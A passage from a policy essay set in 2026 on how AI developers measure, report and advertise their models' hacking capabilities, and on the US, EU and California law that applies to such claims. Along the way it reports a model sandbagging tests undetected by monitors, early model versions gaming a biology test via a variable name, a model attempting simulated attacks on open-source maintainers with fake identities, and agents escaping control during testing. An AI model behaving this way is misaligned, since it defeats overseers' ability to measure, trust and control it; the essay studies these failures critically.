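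A developer avoids most of these burdens if its tests put the model just below the threshold, but its sales staff would rather have the highest score they can defend. A single test can often serve both aims because its results can be reported in different ways. On CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's test suites, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten long hacking tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. Astra solved nine at least once, and its average success rate was 59%.

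Suppose a developer had set its threshold at 50% on this test, though as far as anyone knows OpenAI did not. Sol would be above the threshold if the developer counted tasks solved at least once (60%), and well below it if the developer used the average (27%). Both figures are accurate, so a safety team under pressure to avoid a delay could report the lower one while the sales team advertised the higher one.

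The incentives are not always this simple. A Critical rating brings publicity as well as costs. After the June export controls, a developer also had reason to fear a reputation for danger, which gave even its sales team some interest in a lower score. And a developer can weaken the incentive to understate by paying for safeguards early, because a low result then saves it little. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.

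In the same warning, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI was telling the public to prepare, but a customer could read the scores as a sign that the product had nearly tripled in skill in three months.

OpenAI's framework says it may require less protection for its own models if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, so a competitor's claims in a launch post wouldn't be enough. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but under this policy, measurements of other companies' models can affect OpenAI's own costs.

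### How the same model can get different scores

The choice of test is the easiest part of the measurement to influence. OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag set and another benchmark it had used to identify High models, because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. That was reasonable, but every change of test breaks the comparison with earlier models, and outsiders have to trust the developer's reasons for the change.

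A bad test can also make a model look safer than the evidence supports. On one biology test, Astra scored 0.0% where Sol had scored 7.6%, which might have reassured a reader who saw only the score. But it would be surprising if a generally stronger model had lost the skill altogether. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some early versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable's name.

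With ExploitBench, the likely error was in the other direction, toward a score that was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers had described, then remembered a different published flaw and attacked through that one. OpenAI thinks this kind of memory may have inflated Astra's perfect score. An inflated score does limited harm in a safety decision, because the model gets more protection than it needs, but in an advertisement it misleads the buyer. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 100% score in its opening paragraph on performance and mentions the doubt about it much further down.

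The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt runs arbitrary code. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would therefore get full credit 83% of the time.

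In practice the gain is often smaller, because some tasks are too hard for the model. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula would have predicted 96% within four attempts if every task had been equally hard for Sol. Nobody can convert one score into the other without the underlying results, so a developer that publishes only one decides which the reader sees. OpenAI published both for SRE-Bench.

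An attacker usually needs only one success, so the best result from several attempts is the more suitable figure for a safety report. A security team that pays for every attempt and has to read the failures would learn more from the average.

Limits on the length of a run can also affect scores. On the newer set of 20 flaws that OpenAI built to check its ExploitBench result, the launch table gives Astra 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a ratio of about seven. According to footnote 14, Sol's figure is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using the model at full power wouldn't face. When Sol ran into fewer limits, it scored 11.5%. That reduces Astra's lead to a little over three to one, which is still large but about half what the table suggests. OpenAI disclosed this, but few readers of a launch table check the footnotes.

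The biggest distortion in the launch post comes from OpenAI running ExploitBench and ExploitGym on a version of Astra without the safeguards that protect the public release. This is right for a safety test, since an attacker may get past the safeguards. But the Astra that ordinary customers received in September refuses to write exploits, so OpenAI was advertising a skill that most buyers could not use. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, but according to another footnote, that result came from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

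It would be harder to detect a model deliberately scoring low. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors noticing, Astra succeeded. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved than Sol. But if models can do this, a low score is less reassuring, even when the testers are honest. Under its framework, OpenAI should either use testing methods that overcome the problem or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's capabilities.

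### Has any developer tried harder for its advertisements?

The worst abuse would be for a developer to give its model better tools and more attempts when producing advertised scores than when testing for safety. It would then be selling a more capable model than the one it had judged safe. There seems to be no well-documented case of this happening with hacking tests.

Weak effort in safety tests can lead a developer to report far less than its model can do. Anthropic got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, although METR, an independent testing organisation, had already got 0.51 from the previous version of the model. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. These examples don't show that either company tried harder when it had something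 to sell, because carelessness or lack of time would explain the low scores equally well.

The Astra documents offer some evidence against the suspicion, because in this case OpenAI seems to have tried as hard to find the danger as to advertise it. All five hacking tests in the launch table also appear in the system card. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's usual six-hour limit for the advertised scores, and the card also reports results with no time limit. The laboratory attacks, which used 64 subagents and days of computing, were part of the safety assessment and probably involved more effort than any test in the table.

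A rule of equal elicitation would make this checkable. If a test appears in both an advertisement and a safety report, the developer should put at least as much effort into getting a high score for the safety report as for the advertisement. On a test where more effort can only help, the safety score should then be no lower than the advertised one, apart from chance, and an outsider could compare the two in a few minutes. The rule allows extra effort on the safety test because that does no harm.

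Even with equal elicitation, a developer could advertise a test that it never uses for safety, or run the safety test properly and then explain the result away. The second was common in 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, solved 70% of its professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, yet OpenAI concluded that the model's hacking skill wasn't dangerous and did not say what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind's hacking results that year were low enough to support its conclusion that its model was safe, but it didn't publish the score it would have considered dangerous either.

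### Results with and without safeguards

Researchers distinguish pre-mitigation evaluations, which test a model that doesn't refuse, from post-mitigation evaluations, which test it with safeguards in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that either result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone bypasses its safeguards or steals it. A model may also be harmless even though it agrees to everything, because it lacks the skill to help.

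Bowen and colleagues reviewed what the main developers had published and found that few had reported tests both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without saying how often it still refused, and had not reported results with the safeguards on. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta had publicly described its tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons in a single sentence, which didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details of either kind of test.

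They also ran a small experiment with four models. They estimated the models' dangerous knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused to answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions as open requests closer to what an attacker might ask, and they kept the 39 that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with unsafe requests |
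|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The experiment is a good argument for reporting both knowledge and compliance. Judged by knowledge alone, o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, but GPT-4o complied far more often. The compliance rate of o1 was similar to Gemini's, although o1 would be much more useful to anyone who got around its refusals. The experiment is weak evidence about the models, because making a weapon takes much more than knowing chemistry, and the difference between 10% and 15% of 39 requests is only two requests.

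By 2026 OpenAI was reporting much more of this. Its Astra system card included tests of skill without production safeguards and tests of how well the model resisted attempts to trick it. OpenAI had already announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. For biology, the outside group SecureBio tested a version trained not to refuse and two versions with safeguards. One system card can't show what the whole industry does, and OpenAI was already the most open company in the 2025 review.

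However, OpenAI reported the two kinds of result in different places. The exploit scores in the launch table are all pre-mitigation, with no equivalent scores for the model customers would get. A post-mitigation score on ExploitGym would presumably have been close to zero, which would have been good news for safety but poor advertising.

### Why weapons-related biology stays out of the launch table

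OpenAI treated biology differently in the same launch post. The post's science and health table has four benchmarks, on genetics, medicinal chemistry, life-science research and medical questions. The results most relevant to biological weapons appear only in the system card.

OpenAI could have advertised some of those results. SecureBio reported that Astra scored 57.8% on VCT, a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had ever seen. A version of Astra without refusals also set a record on a test of evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material, and gave the first response to receive full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that the response would work reliably in practice. OpenAI reported all this in the card and didn't promote it in the launch post, but it did present a perfect score for building exploits as one of Astra's main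 achievements.

The framework doesn't explain this contrast, since OpenAI has High and Critical levels for both fields. A likely reason is that hacking tools have many legitimate buyers. A penetration tester needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters, while hardly anyone has an honest use for a model that evades screening. Software is also easier to repair than the human body, since a company can patch a browser within days of learning about a flaw. OpenAI warns in its framework that a novel biological threat could kill millions and that society has few safeguards against one.

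These reasons justify selling security tools more readily than tools for biological weapons. They are weaker reasons to put exploit scores in a general launch post, because most of its readers aren't penetration testers and many organisations take months to patch. Custom may also partly explain why the two fields are treated differently. Security researchers have held public hacking contests for decades, so people see a high exploit score as a competitive achievement, while they would see a record for evading biological screening as an admission of wrongdoing.

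Useful biology is also hard to separate from dangerous biology. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three of the four science comparisons because the models refused most of the questions. If Anthropic's filters block that many questions, these ordinary-looking tests must be fairly close to subjects it considers risky. A cautious competitor's results are also missing from the table, which makes its caution look like a lack of skill.

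Even so, the biology results show that OpenAI can measure a danger in detail, publish the findings and leave them out of its sales material. It did so at a major launch, apparently without losing much. Doing the same with hacking would cost more, because security teams pay for that skill. OpenAI had also warned about biological risk in June 2025, before releasing a model it rated High in July, so a company can leave weapons tests out of a sales table and still warn about the danger.

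### Publishing scores only in the system card

The simplest way to separate measurement from promotion is to keep hacking scores in the system card. Readers would then find the 100% on ExploitBench next to the explanation of why it may be too high. They would also be more likely to see unfavourable results. Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch post left out independent findings that undercut its description of a well-behaved model. OpenAI did report in the card that, during those tests, Astra had attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain free software and created fake identities.

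Journalists would quote the scores anyway, as they did with the capture-the-flag results in December 2025, and competitors' fans would compile their own tables within hours. The separation would therefore be incomplete, but keeping scores out of launch posts could still remove much of a developer's incentive to choose tests for how the results will look there, or to retest a model until it narrowly beats a rival.

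Buyers have a better objection, which is that a security team can't choose a tool without evidence. But the hacking scores in the launch table are poor evidence for most buyers. OpenAI recommended the launch version of Astra for tasks such as reviewing code and writing patches. None of the five tests measures patching, and only one, SEC-bench Pro, is mainly about finding flaws. A buyer would learn more from tests of the version on sale that measure how many real flaws it finds, how many false alarms it raises, whether its patches work and how often it refuses legitimate requests. Developers could advertise those results without using a danger test as a selling point.

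The exception is a product such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI sells to vetted testers as a tool for writing exploits. Its customers need exploit scores, but OpenAI could share these with applicants after vetting them, so that only people who can use the model would see the scores.

### Stating the threshold without the score

A developer could also announce only which threshold a model has reached. OpenAI did this on the day of Astra's launch, when its safety overview gave the model's Critical rating but no hacking score. A coarse label keeps developers from competing over small differences, because two models that score 85.6% and 83.8% may both be rated High. Defenders still learn from the label that they need to prepare.

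A label can be an even better boast than a score, though, because only one company can be the first to announce a Critical model, while any company can claim a new benchmark record. Labels also leave out a lot of detail. A model just above the High threshold would get the same rating as one just below Critical, and the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and makes the final judgement. If the companies had published only labels in 2025, outsiders could not have noticed how weakly some of the test results supported the companies' conclusions.

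Bowen and colleagues therefore recommended threshold reporting only as a minimum. Where full publication would be dangerous, they wanted developers to give the complete methods and results to government institutes, which would write a public summary. This would address most of the concern about secrecy if the institutes have the staff to check the results and are free to say when they disagree.

### Having someone else test and publish

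Outside testers, at least government institutes, have no product to sell. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement and published the results with their caveats. Developers can still use outside results for promotion, and OpenAI later put an AISI result on a sales page without the caveats, but anyone can still check the original.

Independence is hard to achieve because testers need the developer's permission. Under its framework, OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A tester who publishes a harsh report may worry about getting the next model late, or not at all. In their 2025 review, Bowen and colleagues found that outsiders mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get versions without them. Access has improved since then. SecureBio received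 Astra without its biology refusals, and AISI later tested the Astra models with their safeguards off.

Outside testers also have little time, so they have to use whatever they have ready. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical, while AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. The lack of time may partly explain why Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when OpenAI's own experts did, although the two used different targets. If Irregular had been the only tester, Astra might have received a lower rating. Outside tests are therefore a better check on exaggeration than on hidden danger, unless the testers get the same time and computing power as the developer's own staff.

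Commercial testers have mixed incentives too, because a dramatic finding advertises the tester along with the model. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its tests and published its own account, in which Astra solves 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solves 34. Irregular's results also included failures, such as the unsolved Elite challenges, and OpenAI reported these in the card, so there is no sign that either company hid bad news.

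A tester's praise can become promotion. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". He was probably right, but readers may find it harder to see an organisation as a neutral judge after its staff have appeared in a launch post. Bowen and colleagues propose requiring developers to give government agencies access. With that access, the agencies would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to test its models.

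### Splitting the teams

Developers could organize their companies so that the people who test models for danger don't report to the people who sell them. OpenAI already has part of this separation. By November 2026, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its Safety Advisory Group might examine these decisions, and a board committee oversaw them.

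This arrangement protects the safety decision better than the score. The group judges capability and safeguards, not launch posts, and the leaders who can overrule it are also responsible for the company's revenue. Under a stricter version, the testing team would set the tools, attempts and time limits before anyone sees a result, and the sales team could quote a test only after the safety decision is final. This would take little effort and prevent the most obvious distortions. But outsiders couldn't check whether the company followed these rules, so they would have to trust that it did, even during a rushed launch.

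Under all of these arrangements, a cautious developer still pays for safeguards its rivals may skip. OpenAI has proposed that all the leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Common thresholds would make developers less tempted to report a low score, because a competitor with the same score would have to pay for the same safeguards. But developers would still be tempted to advertise a high score, and might be more so, because customers could then compare one company's "Critical" rating with another's.

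## What does the law already say about advertising dangerous tools?

Two kinds of rule could apply to a launch post about hacking skill. Rules on truth forbid false or misleading claims about any product, while rules on promotion forbid certain advertisements even if they are accurate. American and European law has many rules on truth, but its rules on promotion cover only a few products and messages. None of these rules seems to stop a developer from truthfully telling lawful customers that its model is good at hacking.

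### Claims made to customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act is the broadest American rule on truth in advertising. It forbids deceptive practices by almost every business. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. If the seller is addressing specialists, the FTC considers how a reasonable specialist would understand the claim. A seller can also deceive by leaving something out. Before making a factual claim, a seller needs a reasonable basis for it.

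The FTC has used section 5 against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC said the company hadn't tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate; the FTC said it was 53% accurate on ordinary text. The same standard applies to Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI models could outdo almost all humans at finding and exploiting flaws, so Anthropic needed good evidence of how both its model and skilled humans perform.

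OpenAI's August page about The Last Ones is a harder case. The score of 7 out of 10 was true, and OpenAI could reply that the missing caveats were in its system card, but that might not be enough. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge let customers pursue claims that Anthropic had misled them by advertising "5x or 20x more usage" for its Max subscriptions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. Anthropic pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website, but the judge found them too far removed from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case. The ruling is preliminary and concerns usage limits for ordinary consumers, but a developer that keeps its caveats in a separate safety document has a similar problem.

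The exploit scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra are probably more open to complaint, because they came from a version without the public model's safeguards. A reasonable buyer could think the table describes the product on offer, so the strength of a complaint would depend heavily on how clearly OpenAI corrected that impression in its notes.

Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, if a rival's advertisement misrepresents either company's products. If the advertiser relies on a test, the challenger can win by showing that the test doesn't support the claim. In June OpenAI called GPT-5.5-Cyber the most capable single model for finding and patching flaws, based partly on CyberGym, a test that measures neither skill. Anthropic could have challenged that claim, but there is no sign that it did. It has a reason not to sue, because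 it publishes its own comparison tables, which rivals could challenge in turn.

European law is stricter about comparisons. Under a 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which protects business customers, an advertiser that names a competitor must compare features that are relevant, verifiable and representative. OpenAI's narrow lead on CyberGym is verifiable, but a court might well doubt that it is representative.

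### Claims made to investors

Securities law separately bans false or misleading statements. The main American rule, Rule 10b-5, covers statements about important facts made in connection with buying or selling securities, and it applies to private as well as listed companies. The person suing must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", and Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* reports that federal prosecutors in New York have charged two executives with fraud over such claims since 2024.

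Vague boasts are hard to challenge under this rule. Mondaq describes a case in which investors said a software company had exaggerated its AI features. The company had claimed, for example, that it was winning business because it had "the most comprehensive platform". A federal court in California dismissed the case because the statements were either forecasts with proper warnings or puffery, meaning general enthusiasm that gives an investor no definite information.

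By that standard, Amazon's description of Mythos Preview as "a fundamentally new model class" is probably puffery, while a claim of 7 completions in 10 attempts is factual. Anthropic's claim in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world falls between the two, since a court could compare the published scores. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer vague praise to a number, even though the number is more useful to readers.

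A company planning to sell shares to the public also has to be careful about its publicity, even if everything it says is true. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it generally can't offer shares to the public until it has publicly filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft doesn't count. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as a possible offer. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). It made its claim about Mythos 5 eight days after submitting the draft, while the restriction still applied.

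This rule probably doesn't apply to an ordinary launch post, because the SEC exempts factual information that a company regularly publishes for its customers, and Anthropic had been launching models for years. An executive who told an interviewer that a frightening model made the company a good investment would have a much weaker claim to this exemption.

Claims in the share prospectus carry more legal risk, since buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood without showing that it meant to mislead them. The National Law Review notes that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims before the sale. Warnings protect the company, because investors who lose money can't easily complain about a risk they read about. Anthropic gave roughly 80 of the prospectus's 261 main pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SEC chair Paul Atkins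 called this unusual and said his staff were reviewing the filing, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI Risk Disclosures*. An alarming sentence in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of a sales tactic than the same sentence would be in a launch post.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California has a law specifically for AI developers, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own safety framework. OpenAI and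 Anthropic are both well above that figure.

Most launch posts about hacking fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Expert-level help to a human is enough for biological and similar weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A false claim that a model helps people write exploits would therefore usually fall outside the ban. OpenAI's statement that Astra could develop attacks across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step comes much closer to the definition.

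SB 53 also has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A careless statement isn't protected, even if the developer sincerely believed it. The exception would probably protect OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical even if later tests showed that the rating was too high, because the company had evidence and explained its judgement. It would also protect a developer that, reasonably and in good faith, rated a model too low. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

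The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. Bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

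A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, where companies can always safely say nothing. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

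This timing rule may affect launches more than the ban on false statements does. In August OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before its system card was ready. If the model's extra training was a substantial modification, OpenAI needed a risk summary on launch day. The launch post gave the model's threshold rating and some test results, which may have been enough, since SB 53 lets a developer put the summary in a larger document. No public ruling has settled the point.

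New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will let the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice names offensive hacking as one of them. The European Commission can fine a developer that gives it misleading information in response to a formal request, but the Act has no general ban on misleading public statements about a model. Developers that signed the code agreed to publish summaries of their safety reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce a risk.

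A company can break any of these rules on truth by calling a harmless model dangerous in order to sell it, or by calling a dangerous model safe. A developer that publishes an accurate exploit score with the proper caveats complies with them, even if the publicity encourages a rival to build something worse.

### When the promotion is the offence

The clearest American ban on advertising a dangerous tool is 18 U.S.C. § 2512, part of the federal wiretapping law. It covers making, distributing, possessing and advertising devices that intercept communications, according to its full title in Justia's *18 U.S.C. § 2512* (2021). It applies to anyone, not only manufacturers, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

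The advertising ban has two parts. The first covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060*, Congress had in mind devices such as a microphone disguised as a wristwatch and a transmitter hidden in a martini olive, and it specifically excluded the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. The second part covers any device if the advertisement promotes it for secret interception. For example, a shop can legally sell an ordinary baby monitor but commits a crime if it advertises the monitor for eavesdropping on the neighbours.

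The ban can also cover software. In 2014 the maker of StealthGenie, a phone app for secretly monitoring someone's calls and messages, pleaded guilty to selling and advertising an interception device and paid a $500,000 fine.

The "primarily useful" test fits AI models badly, since even GPT-5.6-Cyber has a large lawful use in testing networks with their owners' permission. In the 1978 case *Schweihs*, an appeals court held that Congress had deliberately not restricted equipment designed for ordinary, open uses, even if someone could also use it secretly. OpenJurist's *United States v. Herring* quotes the passage, though the full court later overturned the *Herring* decision. The test of what the advertisement promotes fits better, because it can apply to a product with many good uses. But a version for hacking would have to be based on unauthorised access rather than secrecy, since security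 testers often have legitimate reasons not to tell the staff they are testing.

Section 2512 also has an exception that resembles the way OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their hacking models. A seller may advertise an interception device if it sends the advertisement only to a domestic communications provider or to a government agency authorised to use one. A similar rule for AI could let OpenAI send exploit scores to approved security testers but not publish them in a general launch post.

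In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply or offer a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for unauthorised access. An offer for sale can therefore be illegal even if it contains no false statement. A developer that vets its customers and monitors what they do can make a good case that it believed misuse was unlikely. That case would be weaker if the developer had seen many approved customers misuse the model and kept selling it.

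### Grokster and Remington

American courts have also held companies responsible for what they encouraged customers to do. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued two makers of free file-sharing software, whose users mostly copied songs and films illegally. In an earlier case about video recorders, the Supreme Court had protected sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. It ruled in *Grokster* that this protection didn't cover a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear statements or other active steps.

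The Court found several signs of that aim. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service known for illegal copying. They hadn't tried to build filters, and they earned more from advertising as more people used the software. The Court added that without other evidence of intent, lacking filters or knowing that some customers would break the law wouldn't have been enough to make the companies liable.

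OpenAI's posts look fairly safe under the *Grokster* test. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as a tool for defenders, vetted its customers and told them to define which systems they had permission to test. The hardest part of its August launch post to defend was the green tick for decrypting a browser's cookies, but OpenAI didn't urge anyone to steal from strangers. *Grokster* is also a copyright case, so courts wouldn't automatically apply it to computer crime.

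Another difference from the file-sharing case is less favourable to developers. The makers of the file-sharing software couldn't see or stop most of what users did after downloading it. OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls, so it can refuse requests, record them and cut off customers. A court could reasonably expect more of a company with that much control. This wouldn't apply to the developer of a downloadable model such as Kimi K3, who is in a position closer to that of the defendants in *Grokster*.

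The Remington case tested whether a company could be liable for how it marketed a lawful weapon. In 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, using a rifle sold under Remington's Bushmaster brand. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but not if they knowingly break a law on sales or marketing. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let the victims' families argue that Remington had knowingly broken such a law by promoting the rifle for illegal attacks on people, for example in an advertisement in which it told "forces of opposition" to bow down.

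In 2022, Remington's insurers paid $73 million to settle a lawsuit by families of Sandy Hook victims over the company's rifle advertisements. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the advertisements were unlawful or had influenced the gunman. In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit accusing Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies of helping drug cartels. The Court found that the companies' military-style marketing added little to Mexico's case, since many law-abiding people also wanted those guns.

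A victim of an AI-assisted attack would have similar trouble. The families said that Remington had glorified using its rifle against people, but AI developers mostly advertise their models for protection. The victim would also have to show that the advertisement contributed to the crime, and researchers have found no good public evidence that attackers changed their plans because of a launch post.

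The FTC has recently become less willing to hold companies responsible for what users might do with their tools. In December 2025 it withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce detailed fake product reviews. The order had treated the tool as harmful because of its likely use, but the FTC said that possible misuse wasn't a good enough reason.

### Could a government ban true boasts?

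In the United States, a ban on truthful hacking scores would raise a free speech problem under the First Amendment. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about advertising by an electricity company, the government can freely ban advertisements that mislead people or promote illegal activity. To restrict other advertisements, it must show that it has a substantial interest and that the restriction directly serves that interest and goes no further than necessary.

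Preventing cyberattacks is clearly a substantial interest, but the rest of the test would be much harder to pass. The government would need evidence that launch posts cause attacks or make them worse, and little such evidence exists. A judge would also ask why the government couldn't try limiting who may use the models, or requiring caveats, before restricting what people may say about them.

Congress let pharmacists mix certain drugs without the usual safety approval, provided they didn't advertise those drugs. In *Thompson v. Western States* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban because the government had other ways to keep the practice small. A rule that let OpenAI sell an exploit-writing model but forbade the company to say how well it worked would have much the same weakness. The ban in section 2512 is easier to defend because secret interception is generally illegal.

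A government can more easily require a developer to add facts to an advertisement than forbid it to speak. Since *Zauderer* in 1985, courts have generally let governments require plain factual statements in advertisements to prevent deception. A state could probably require OpenAI to print "undefended network" next to its score on The Last Ones. It would have more trouble regulating a research paper or an interview, because these aren't simply advertisements and usually get stronger protection.

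Other countries have more freedom than the United States to restrict advertising. The European Union bans most tobacco advertising in newspapers, on the radio and online, although tobacco is legal to buy. A European ban on advertising hacking skill would therefore be easier to defend in court than an American one.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of December 2026, there was no public record of a regulator or court accusing a developer of exaggerating a model's hacking skill, or of breaking the law by advertising that skill truthfully. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June were about access and a jailbreak, not advertising. The known investigations and lawsuits over AI developers' safety claims are about whether companies made their models or their testing sound safer than they were.

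The FTC's investigation comes closest to addressing marketing. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). An official said the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an Axios source, the subpoenas asked for some of the companies' marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards (cited in Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The FTC could therefore examine claims about hacking skill, but it hasn't said that it will.

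Several states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Florida was the first, in June, and accused the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. At least eight more states followed in October, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They focused on harm to children and other users, but also said OpenAI had misled people into thinking ChatGPT was adequately tested.

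California's suit of 16 November is the one most directly about hacking. The state says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that the July break-in at Hugging Face was foreseeable because the company tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*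 (2026).

California sued OpenAI under its general Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). News reports mention no claim under SB 53, perhaps because its definition of catastrophic risk is so narrow. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, although the court could count many more. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to hand over profits, would matter much more to the company.

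California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't object to selling such models as security tools. In October he said they could be "legitimate tools for cyber defense", but that their developers had a legal responsibility to keep them from carrying out or enabling attacks (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). If California wins, developers will have to be more careful about calling their testing safe, but they could still advertise an accurate score on ExploitGym.

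## What would a workable norm require?

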